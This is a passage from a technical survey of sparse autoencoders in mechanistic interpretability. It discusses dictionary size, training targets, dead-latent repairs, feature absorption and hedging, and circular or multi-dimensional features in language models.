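The gains shrink as the dictionary grows, but this may be partly because the larger autoencoders were trained on too few tokens. Every autoencoder was trained on 300 million tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the number needed for GPT-2 Small grows as about n^0.6, where n is the dictionary size. By that rule, the largest dictionary needs 18 times as many tokens as the smallest.

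Stitching adds a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and now counts it twice, so the new latent has to replace the old ones. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary to sort the latents.

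Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below the similarity threshold when compared with the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder reconstructed inputs with this phrase much worse than other inputs. The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the overlapping ones, and the error fell on average at each stage. Larger dictionaries therefore both add information and redescribe what was already there.

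Some of the redescribing latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a blue-square latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder fitted to the decoder directions of another. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. For example, it described the direction of an Albert Einstein latent using latents of its own for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E, and that of an Android operating system latent using ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

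Given descriptions of these parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. But the four alternatives were random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may well contain something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. The researchers also had to choose the meta-SAE's size, so its parts are no more certain to be basic units than the latents they explain.

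Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied two fairly small language models, and their evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that large ones consist of combinations.

### The same features at different resolutions?

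Bricken and colleagues interpret splitting more favourably. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of true features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a smaller dictionary would give one broad latent for each cluster. An analyst who chose the wrong size would still see the true features, but in more or less detail. A small dictionary could also be a useful summary of a large model. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly describes dictionary size as an indirect control over how fine-grained the latents are.

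The geometry partly supports the idea that a smaller dictionary gives a coarser picture of the same features. Latents for base64 text have similar directions across dictionaries of different sizes, as do latents for Arabic script. But a coarser dictionary should still cover "make sure" with a broader latent, and the smallest GPT-2 dictionary had nothing close to it. Bricken and colleagues also saw latents both split and merge as the dictionary grew, so the finer latents do not simply subdivide the coarser ones.

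Dorrell's result is a more basic problem for the conjecture. With an L1 penalty and unlimited latents, the optimum is one latent for each direction in the data, whatever features the network has. Making the dictionary larger is therefore not a way to reach an ideal set of features, though one may exist. The analogy with resolution works best for comparing dictionaries of similar sizes, where an analyst can often match a broad latent in the smaller dictionary to the narrower ones that replace it in the larger.

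### Choosing by description length

If the ordinary loss can't identify the right size, a different criterion might. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activation vectors, among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Describing one vector takes up to about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

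where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits for each active latent's value. A larger dictionary may lower L0, but it takes more bits to identify each active latent. This stops the dictionary from growing without limit.

For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens needs only one active latent, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, apparently because it multiplies the two terms that its formula adds. With that corrected, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by much less. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favors the autoencoder, because its reconstruction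 is not exact and the other two are.

In a test of the criterion on images of handwritten digits, small dictionaries with many active latents learned fragments and blobs, while large dictionaries with few active latents learned nearly whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. This result is encouraging, but strokes are easy to judge by eye.

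Minimizing description length can also discourage latents for false combinations of features. In the earlier example of two independent features, each on for 10% of inputs, a third latent for the pair makes the description longer, so it is correctly left out. But the third latent makes the description shorter once the features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, instead of the 1% expected by chance. That is a correlation of only 0.16, and many pairs of related concepts in text are surely more correlated than that.

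On the colours and shapes, the criterion wrongly favours the nine combinations over the six true latents, as the ordinary penalties do. Coding each latent separately takes 5.5 bits for the six true latents and 4.5 bits for the nine combinations. The six take more bits than necessary because separate coding doesn't account for an object having only one colour and one shape. A code that did would need 3.17 bits for either dictionary, so the totals would differ only by the small number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

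Whether a larger dictionary is worth the extra bits also depends on how much error the researcher will accept. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries with 12,288 and 98,304 latents have the same L0, but the larger one uses about 132 more bits per token and lowers the error from 1.46 to 1.14.

### Features that vary continuously

Counting features assumes that each one is a single direction. If some features are continuous and have several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, they may have no natural number of latents. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc.

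Such a feature competes with rare features for latents. Suppose that a feature's loss falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents, and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum, adding a latent to any feature would reduce the total loss by the same amount, so a feature of frequency p receives latents in proportion to p^(1/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is smaller, common features take most of the new latents, and the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

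In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features because nearly all the other latents went to that one feature.

It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for points on spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they looked at how often latents in two Gemma Scope autoencoders fire. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to mean an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, which the model does not cover. They also guessed, from the scaling laws of language models, that α is between 0.07 and 0.34.

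The best evidence against runaway splitting of this kind is that, when the feature in the artificial data varied in strength as well as position, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Features in real networks do seem to vary in strength. The Gemma Scope dictionaries also had few latents with nearly identical directions, although one would expect many if they were covering continuous features piece by piece. Both findings make runaway splitting less likely, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

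### How researchers choose a size

In practice, researchers train dictionaries of a few sizes and compare them by whatever measures they have. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies models that segment medical images, compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. It chose 16 because the smaller dictionary had broader latents and the larger one had more unused latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* chose an expansion factor of 4 using only reconstruction measures, before looking at any known concept.

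The best dictionary size can depend on the measure used. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested dictionaries of 320 to 2,560 latents on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Explanations were most faithful to the model at 640 latents, but matched clinical knowledge best at 1,280.

*ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, counted the latents that were active on at least one of 50,000 training examples. This number rose from 1,497 to 9,228 as the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. Because the number grew much more slowly than the dictionary, the study chose the smallest size, which has exactly as many latents as dimensions. That choice uses latents efficiently, but the largest dictionary had over four times as many active latents as dimensions. A researcher who expected superposition would not choose the smallest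 size, because it leaves no room for more features than dimensions.

These comparisons can show that a dictionary is wasteful or too coarse for a task, but not how many features the network has. Before claiming that a network has a particular feature, an analyst should therefore check that a matching latent appears at several dictionary sizes. Even then, the latent could represent a combination of features that the training objective favors at every size.

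The theory implies that the dictionary needs more latents than the activations have dimensions, and that some number of latents is correct. That number depends on how many features the network has and how rare they are, and nobody has measured either.

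## Choosing the training target and procedure

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to reproduce the activation vector, with reconstruction measured by unweighted squared error. The toy model's loss instead weights the error on each feature by that feature's importance to the task.

### Squared error and importance

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one. When active, feature A has strength 10 and feature B has strength 1. A later layer computes 0.1a + 5b from their strengths a and b, so A adds 1 to the output and B adds 5.

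| Feature the autoencoder leaves out | Squared error in the activation vector | Squared error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 25 |

If features A and B are equally common, an autoencoder with one latent learns A, although losing B damages the output 25 times as much as losing A. Adding a second latent may not help, because under an L0 penalty with λ above 1, activating a latent for B increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error.

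A resembles at least one direction in GPT-2 Small. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, examined the direction along which the activations in layer 10 vary most. At every position except the first, they replaced the component along this direction with one from a different text. This barely changed the model's predictions, and it changed them less than the same replacement did for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance. Yet 593 latents of a standard autoencoder formed a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction. The same cluster contained only two latents from an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output.

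A small reconstruction error can also greatly worsen the model's predictions. In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the activation vector for the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the others. Gao and colleagues found that their autoencoders reconstructed these vectors unusually well relative to their length, yet substituting the reconstructions hurt predictions more there than at other positions. Squared error is still a fair guide within one design. When the team varied only the dictionary size, the harm to predictions followed the squared error in a power law.

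Braun and colleagues point out that a feature's importance would not matter if the network used a small, finite set of features, because the autoencoder could then learn all of them. Importance matters when a limited dictionary or a low L0 forces the autoencoder to omit some features, which is probably the normal case.

Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in ignoring the network's output during training, because they could then use the latents' effects on the output as an independent check. Braun and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network should account for its performance, so training may as well aim for that directly. This aim is reasonable, but under it the effects on the output can no longer serve as an independent check.

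### Training on the network's output

Braun and colleagues insert the autoencoder's reconstruction into the language model, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ f_i

The KL divergence measures how far the altered next-token probabilities ŷ are from the original probabilities y. The second term is the usual L1 penalty. Training with this loss is called end-to-end training.

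For a small reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, the divergence is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. End-to-end training therefore resembles training on a weighted squared error. A small error along the direction w_i of a single feature has weight w_iᵀFw_i, which is the closest counterpart to the toy model's importance I_i.

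A drawback of the weighting is that it barely constrains the reconstruction in directions where F is close to zero, because errors there add almost nothing to the loss. For instance, GPT-2 rescales the activation vector before passing it to each component, so the vector's overall length has little effect on the predictions. In layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the originals at positions after the first, compared with 92% for a standard autoencoder. Two end-to-end runs with different random seeds also learned quite different directions, and the activations in later layers moved far from their original values, so the reconstructions apparently led to the same predictions through different computations.

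A second version reduces this problem by adding the squared error in the activations of all later layers to the training loss. The table compares three autoencoders for layer 6 that degrade the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
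| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both new versions raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as the standard autoencoder did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but doubling the standard autoencoder's data or making its dictionary two thirds larger did not noticeably narrow the gap.

The version with later activations learned similar directions from different seeds, and its latents were at least as easy to explain as the standard ones, according to automated scoring. It also seemed to split some features less. The standard autoencoder had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "goes by" and "killed by", while the new version's latents responded to "by" in many contexts. But the new version had 48 latents in a cluster for line breaks and the marker between texts, where the standard one had two.

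Part of the improvement was to be expected, because the researchers judged the autoencoders by nearly the same quantity that the new versions minimise. A lower L0 at the same loss shows that the new versions give a more efficient description of what affects the output, but not that their latents are closer to the network's features.

### Transcoders and weight decomposition

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Each latent reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output, so its weights describe a step of the computation.

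One version of superposition theory supports the transcoder's target, a layer's output, at least as directly as it supports reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues think that a small network in superposition approximately simulates a much larger and sparser one. A transcoder could be that larger network, since it has the same form as a layer of neurons but more units, few of them active at once. This also assumes that one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can compute the output features from the input vector. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because its premises are about how a network stores features. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, computing features requires more width than storing them.

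The evidence on transcoders is mixed. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. It counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent's encoder direction exceeded 0.95. By this measure, a TopK autoencoder recovered 84.9% of the features and a transcoder 23.6%. But the transcoder's target was another linear mixture of the same features, so the test contained no computation for it to model. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report that transcoders are more interpretable than sparse autoencoders.

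Another approach, parameter decomposition, splits the trained weights into components. Braun and colleagues worry that sparse autoencoders may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation, and parameter decomposition avoids this concern. In the toy model, the matrix W could be split into n matrices that sum to W, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. An input with three active features uses only three of these matrices. Finding them would reveal the feature directions without decomposing any activation vector. In a real network, however, the weights both read existing features and write new ones, and the theory does not specify how to divide them. The theory therefore supports this target less directly than reconstructing activations.

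### Latents that never fire

Many latents can stop firing during training, whatever the target. If a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every example, its value is zero and the reconstruction error provides no gradient for its encoder or decoder weights, so it usually stays dead. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they did nothing to prevent this, along with much worse reconstruction and wasted computation.

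Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. They did this at four points in the first 100,000 of a million training steps:

1. They identified the latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. For each one, they drew an input at random, with probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss on it. Badly reconstructed inputs were therefore the most likely choices.
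3. They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder weights along that input. They made the encoder weights only a fifth as long as the average for live latents, so that the latent would fire weakly at first.
4. They set the latent's encoder offset to zero and reset the optimiser's records for the changed weights.

This resampling method lowered the loss and produced more latents that looked interpretable than no resampling or a random restart. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if the team resampled too often.

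A count of dead latents misses those that are nearly dead. In some dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents that fired on about one token in ten million. Almost none of these were interpretable, while almost all the latents in the more active group were. In Neel Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. The direction reappeared with other random seeds, which he took as a sign that it was a real property of the language model. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread offers a different explanation, that the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction. If so, the training method can produce agreement between seeds, and that agreement alone is not evidence of a real feature.

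Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss instead of resampling. They used a set of dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the error left by the live latents, and added 1/32 of the squared error of that reconstruction to the main loss. This gives the dead latents a gradient again and requires about 10% more computation. They also started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, then let the two change separately. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. The matched starting weights also improved reconstruction substantially, and Anthropic used them in its replication of gated and TopK autoencoders, reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

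These repairs may influence which features an autoencoder finds, so Braun and colleagues avoided resampling. A resampled latent starts as a copy of one activation vector. According to superposition theory, that vector is a sum of several features, which training still has to separate. Braun and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate left fewer latents in use, with little change in the trade-off between L0 and the model's loss. The number of latents in use is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a network has.

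### Scale, offsets and data

Other parts of the recipe prevent less visible failures.

| Step | Failure it prevents | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the length of each decoder direction | Training shrinks the latents' values and lengthens the directions to match | The L1 penalty falls, but L0 and the reconstruction stay the same |
| Remove the part of each gradient that would only change a direction's length | The Adam optimiser keeps a record of length changes that the fixed length then cancels | A slightly higher loss |
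| Subtract a learned offset before encoding | The latents have to represent a constant part of the activations | Poor results on toy data that contain an offset |
| Scale all activation vectors to the same length | A few long vectors dominate the squared error | The average error depends mainly on those vectors |

A plain L1 penalty requires decoder vectors of fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate. TopK has no L1 penalty, so the constraint is optional, but Gao and colleagues kept it because it slightly improved reconstruction.

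Scaling the inputs also changes the training target. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens. If the first token's vector is ten times as long as each of the others, it accounts for about 61% of the text's total squared length (100/163). After scaling, it accounts for 1/64. Neither share measures how much the token matters to the output, so both weightings are arbitrary, though the scaled one is more even.

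The amount of data matters most for rare features. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors without repeating any, and found that their latents looked sharper with more data. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about 800 times in that dataset, but only about five times in 50 million vectors, the most that Cunningham and colleagues used. Braun and colleagues saw little improvement in their standard autoencoders between 200 million and 800 million tokens. This is compatible with the finding of Bricken and colleagues, because Braun and colleagues measured averages over all tokens, which rare features barely affect.

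### Theory that came afterwards

Researchers developed these repairs largely by trial and error. Anthropic's list of further training improvements includes a notice that the team had changed its views on two of them by March 2024. Tang and colleagues later tried to explain why the repairs are necessary.

They assume that features are so rare that at most one is active on average, and approximate the loss by adding up the errors on each feature alone. If one also fixes which features activate which latents, this loss is biconvex, meaning that it is convex in either the encoder or the decoder weights when the other set is held fixed. As in classical dictionary learning, the joint problem is not convex, so a point where changing either set alone cannot reduce the loss may be far from the best solution.

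Their example has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. One latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (1/2, 1/2), and the other is dead. When either feature is active alone at strength 1, the reconstruction is (1/2, 1/2) and the squared error is 1/2, so the total error over the two cases is 1. The correct dictionary has no error, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder of the live latent cannot lower the total.

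Making the live latent represent one feature cleanly would not lower the total error either, since the other feature would then contribute an error of 1. The obstacle is the dead latent. With a plain ReLU encoder, Bricken and colleagues' resampling could point it along (0, 1), which would immediately lower the total error to about 0.80 and let training separate the features.

Tang and colleagues prove that such points exist for every achievable grouping in which each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. They conclude that gradient descent can get trapped there. This goes further than the theorem, because changing both sets of weights together may still lower the loss. They also report that resampling lowered the final loss of an autoencoder trained on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. That fits their explanation, but having more latents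 in use would also lower the loss.

The approximation is weak at realistic sparsity. The guaranteed limit on its error is n²(1 − S)² times the largest possible squared error, where n is the number of features and S is the probability that a feature is inactive. In the paper's benchmark, n is 1,000 and S is 0.99, so the limit is 100 times the largest possible squared error and guarantees nothing.

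So far, the theory has done more to explain an existing repair than to improve the training method. It did lead to a new technique, feature anchoring, which pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. On the artificial data, anchoring raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. The gain looks larger on embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. With 30 anchors, the average similarity between the class averages and their best-matching latents rose from 0.52 to 0.85 for TopK. But averages of image embeddings often resemble one another, so latents near 30 of them may match many other classes too. Anchoring also requires the researcher to know some of the directions that a sparse autoencoder is supposed to discover.

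The theory narrows the choice of training target. Its premises describe activation vectors, so they give no reason to expect that training only on the model's output will recover feature directions. But they do not determine how to weight errors, or whether to reproduce a layer's own activations or predict the next layer's. The theory implies that rare features require a lot of data, but otherwise leaves the training procedure open. Researchers adopted the other steps, which correct faults in the optimisation and the sparsity penalty, because they worked.

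## Features that break the theory's assumptions

In the main toy model experiments, each feature switches on independently of the others and has a single direction. Features of real text can break both assumptions. Every dog is an animal, and "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so these features are not independent. A place on a map takes two numbers to describe, so a single direction is not enough to represent it. With features like these, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly and still learn the wrong latents.

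### Hierarchy and absorption

Suppose a parent feature such as "animal" has direction p and a child feature such as "dog" has a perpendicular direction c. Both directions have length one, both features have strength 1 when active, and the child never occurs without the parent. The only possible activation vectors are 0, p and p + c.

A dictionary with latents along p and c reconstructs all three, but both latents must be active on p + c. If the child's latent points along p + c instead, it can reconstruct p + c by itself, as long as the parent latent stays off. The encoder can keep it off by reading the parent along p − c, which gives 1 on p and 0 on p + c. Reconstruction is still perfect. On p + c, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and total activity from 2 to 1.41, the same reduction as for the blue-square latent. The new dictionary would reconstruct c incorrectly if c occurred alone, but c never does.

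*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the child's latent takes over the parent's direction. An analyst who saw the parent's latent fire on cats, horses and sheep would probably label it "animal" and not notice that it never fires on dogs.

An L1 penalty provably favours every increase in absorption. The proof has the encoder read the parent along p − δc and points the child's latent along c + δp, so that δ = 0 is the true dictionary and δ = 1 is full absorption. It lets the child's direction grow longer, which exaggerates the reduction in the penalty. With that length fixed at one, the total activity on p + c is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41. An L0 penalty rewards only full absorption, because both latents stay active until δ reaches 1.

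Trained autoencoders behave as the proof predicts. An L1 autoencoder learned all four perpendicular features when they fired independently. When one feature (the child) fired only together with a more common one (the parent), the autoencoder absorbed the parent into the child's latent. Absorption was partial when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, with the parent latent firing at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both.

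To look for absorption in language models, the team needed a parent feature with reliable labels and chose the first letter of a token. One Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It stays off on the token "short", although a linear probe classifies that token correctly. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. This latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of its direction along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

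Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Their measure probably misses many cases, since it counts only those where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent accounts for most of the effect. But first letters are an extreme kind of hierarchy, since every word is a child of some letter, and the rates may not carry over to other features.

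### Correlation and hedging

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. When the dictionary is too small, a latent for one feature can include part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

Take p and c again, but with a single latent that has no offset and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on another 10%. A latent along p misses the child every time, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the latent tilts towards c by an angle θ, the error becomes

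0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

This is smallest, at 0.070, when the angle is about 17 degrees, so the best latent is roughly 0.96p + 0.29c, which matches neither feature. A wrong L0 causes similar mixing, but here the dictionary has no latent for the child, and allowing more latents to be active would not add one.

An autoencoder with fewer latents than features can mix features together in one latent if the features are correlated, but not if they are independent. In a test with two independent features and one latent, the latent learned the more common feature exactly, and the decoder's offset accounted for the average of the other. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent also gained a negative component of the other feature, and a stronger L1 penalty did not remove it. An autoencoder with two latents recovered both features despite the correlation.

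To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represented, their directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The old latents did shift this way, far more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones. In one case, the existing latent that shifted most along the direction of a new latent for CSS style sheets was the one for "rel", the HTML attribute that links to them.

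The shift exceeded a random baseline even with 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. This is weaker evidence of hedging than the steep increase at small sizes. Trained directions tend to lie where the activations vary most, so the shift would probably exceed a baseline of random directions even without hedging.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the features | one occurs only, or nearly only, with the other | any correlation |
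| Part of the loss that causes it | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Latents | both features have one, but the parent's misses cases | one feature has none and leaks into others |
| Worse when the dictionary is | larger | smaller |

A researcher can't avoid both problems by changing the dictionary size, since reducing one makes the other worse.

### Features with more than one dimension

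*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds an example of the second. A position that can fall anywhere on a circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

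Autoencoders tend to cover such a circle with many latents, each responsible for a short arc, because if only a few latents spanned the plane, most points would need two at once. Engels and colleagues therefore searched for circles by grouping latents with similar directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time and looking at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

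*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same tiling for other manifolds, the smooth curves and surfaces along which a network may arrange a concept's values. For instance, latents for years respond to overlapping stretches of time. The smooth shape appears only when many of these latents are combined, so an analyst who reads them one at a time would miss it.

Larger models also use these circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues moved the model's position on the weekday circle to another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

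### Can one-dimensional features form a circle?

A circle of activation vectors can arise from one-dimensional features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model's ReLU network on real text. Each of their 10,000 features is the presence or absence of one word in a passage, so each is one-dimensional by construction. The directions of the twelve months still formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs with February and December more often than with August.

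Interference can help when features are correlated, whereas the original toy models treat it as noise for the ReLU to remove. In the extreme case of two features that always have equal values, a single dimension that returns their average is correct for both. In Prieto and colleagues' network, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", and the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel. A linear map could read each month with 98% of its variance explained. The two coordinates of the months' circle could not carry that much information about twelve words, so the circle is the most visible projection of an arrangement with more dimensions.

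*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the month circle for word embeddings from the fact that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues find that the circle persists even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months, so direct co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the season, that also affects which other words appear. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

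The weekday circle also looks less continuous than it did in 2024. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift Mistral's activations towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduce the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but find that they are at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" cause shifts of similar size. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

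Gupta and colleagues also varied how certain the day was in a sentence, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". As certainty fell, activations moved towards the centre and mostly stayed near the line for one of the two days. A separate one-dimensional feature for each day would behave the same way if its strength represented certainty. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a dot product of 0.62 with their neighbours, so an ordinary ReLU latent with a suitable offset can isolate each day at full strength. A dictionary with one latent per day may therefore describe the network quite well.

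Weekdays are discrete, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result may not extend to colours or other continuous concepts. Prieto and colleagues give two cases where correlations can't explain the shape. They trained one network to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, and another to judge the relative positions of American cities. No pair of inputs occurred more than once, yet the first network learned a circle and the second a map. Keeping only the two map coordinates lowered the second network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

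Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because the network needs the number itself and not just whether something is present. Each map coordinate is still one-dimensional, but it breaks the assumption that features are usually zero and never negative. Every city has a longitude, and half of the longitudes are negative when measured from the centre of the map.

A model can also represent its inputs on a circle without doing the calculation there. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama represents months on a circle but adds to them with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts the result back into a month. Intervening on the circle would still change the answer, because it changes the month that enters the sum.

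### How the latents changed the theory

Elhage and colleagues expected feature directions in real networks to be less evenly spread than in their main experiments. When they trained small models on correlated features, some of the features merged into one, which they compared to PCA, and they wrote that a comprehensive theory was still far off. A year later, Bricken and colleagues stopped assuming that feature directions were evenly spaced because their latents clustered, and they speculated that some clusters might be manifolds.

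This evidence is partly circular, because absorption can create clusters. Suppose a network represents "animal", "dog" and "cat" with perpendicular unit vectors p, c₁ and c₂, where "animal" is the parent of the other two. If the "dog" and "cat" latents both absorb the parent, they point along p + c₁ and p + c₂, which have a cosine similarity of 1/2. The latents would then form a cluster even though the network's directions are all perpendicular.

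Prieto and colleagues' network provides better evidence, because they could read the feature directions from its weights without an autoencoder. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned at 800 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In their account, this happens because filtering out interference requires a direction of length about one for every feature, whereas exploiting correlations requires a total squared length of only about m, the number of dimensions. The revised theory therefore makes a testable link between the geometry and a training setting.

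This part of the revision seems to be a good example of using the method's results to improve the theory. The latents gave researchers reason to suspect a problem, and an experiment that didn't depend on the latents supported a more specific explanation.

The change from directions to multi-dimensional features is closer to protecting the theory from counterexamples. Engels and colleagues propose that activation vectors are sums of sparse, low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If a concept turns out not to have a single direction, a defender of this hypothesis can give it another dimension. Their test for irreducibility is meant to prevent that, but in practice it measures a degree of irreducibility, which they admit may be subjective. Read strictly, their definition would exclude seven isolated points on a circle, since a line through two of them separates a lower-dimensional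 part from the rest. They also say they don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. The hypothesis needs a way to determine a feature's dimension before anyone looks at the activations.

### Building the structure into the autoencoder

Some newer designs are based on an explicit assumption about how features relate, and their training is changed to match. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces Matryoshka autoencoders, which are based on the assumption that general features should be useful without the specific ones. Training optimises several nested dictionaries at once, and each must reconstruct the input by itself. Suppose the innermost dictionary has only the parent latent. On p + c, the inner squared error is 2 if that latent stays off and 1 if it fires at 1, so the inner loss discourages absorption.

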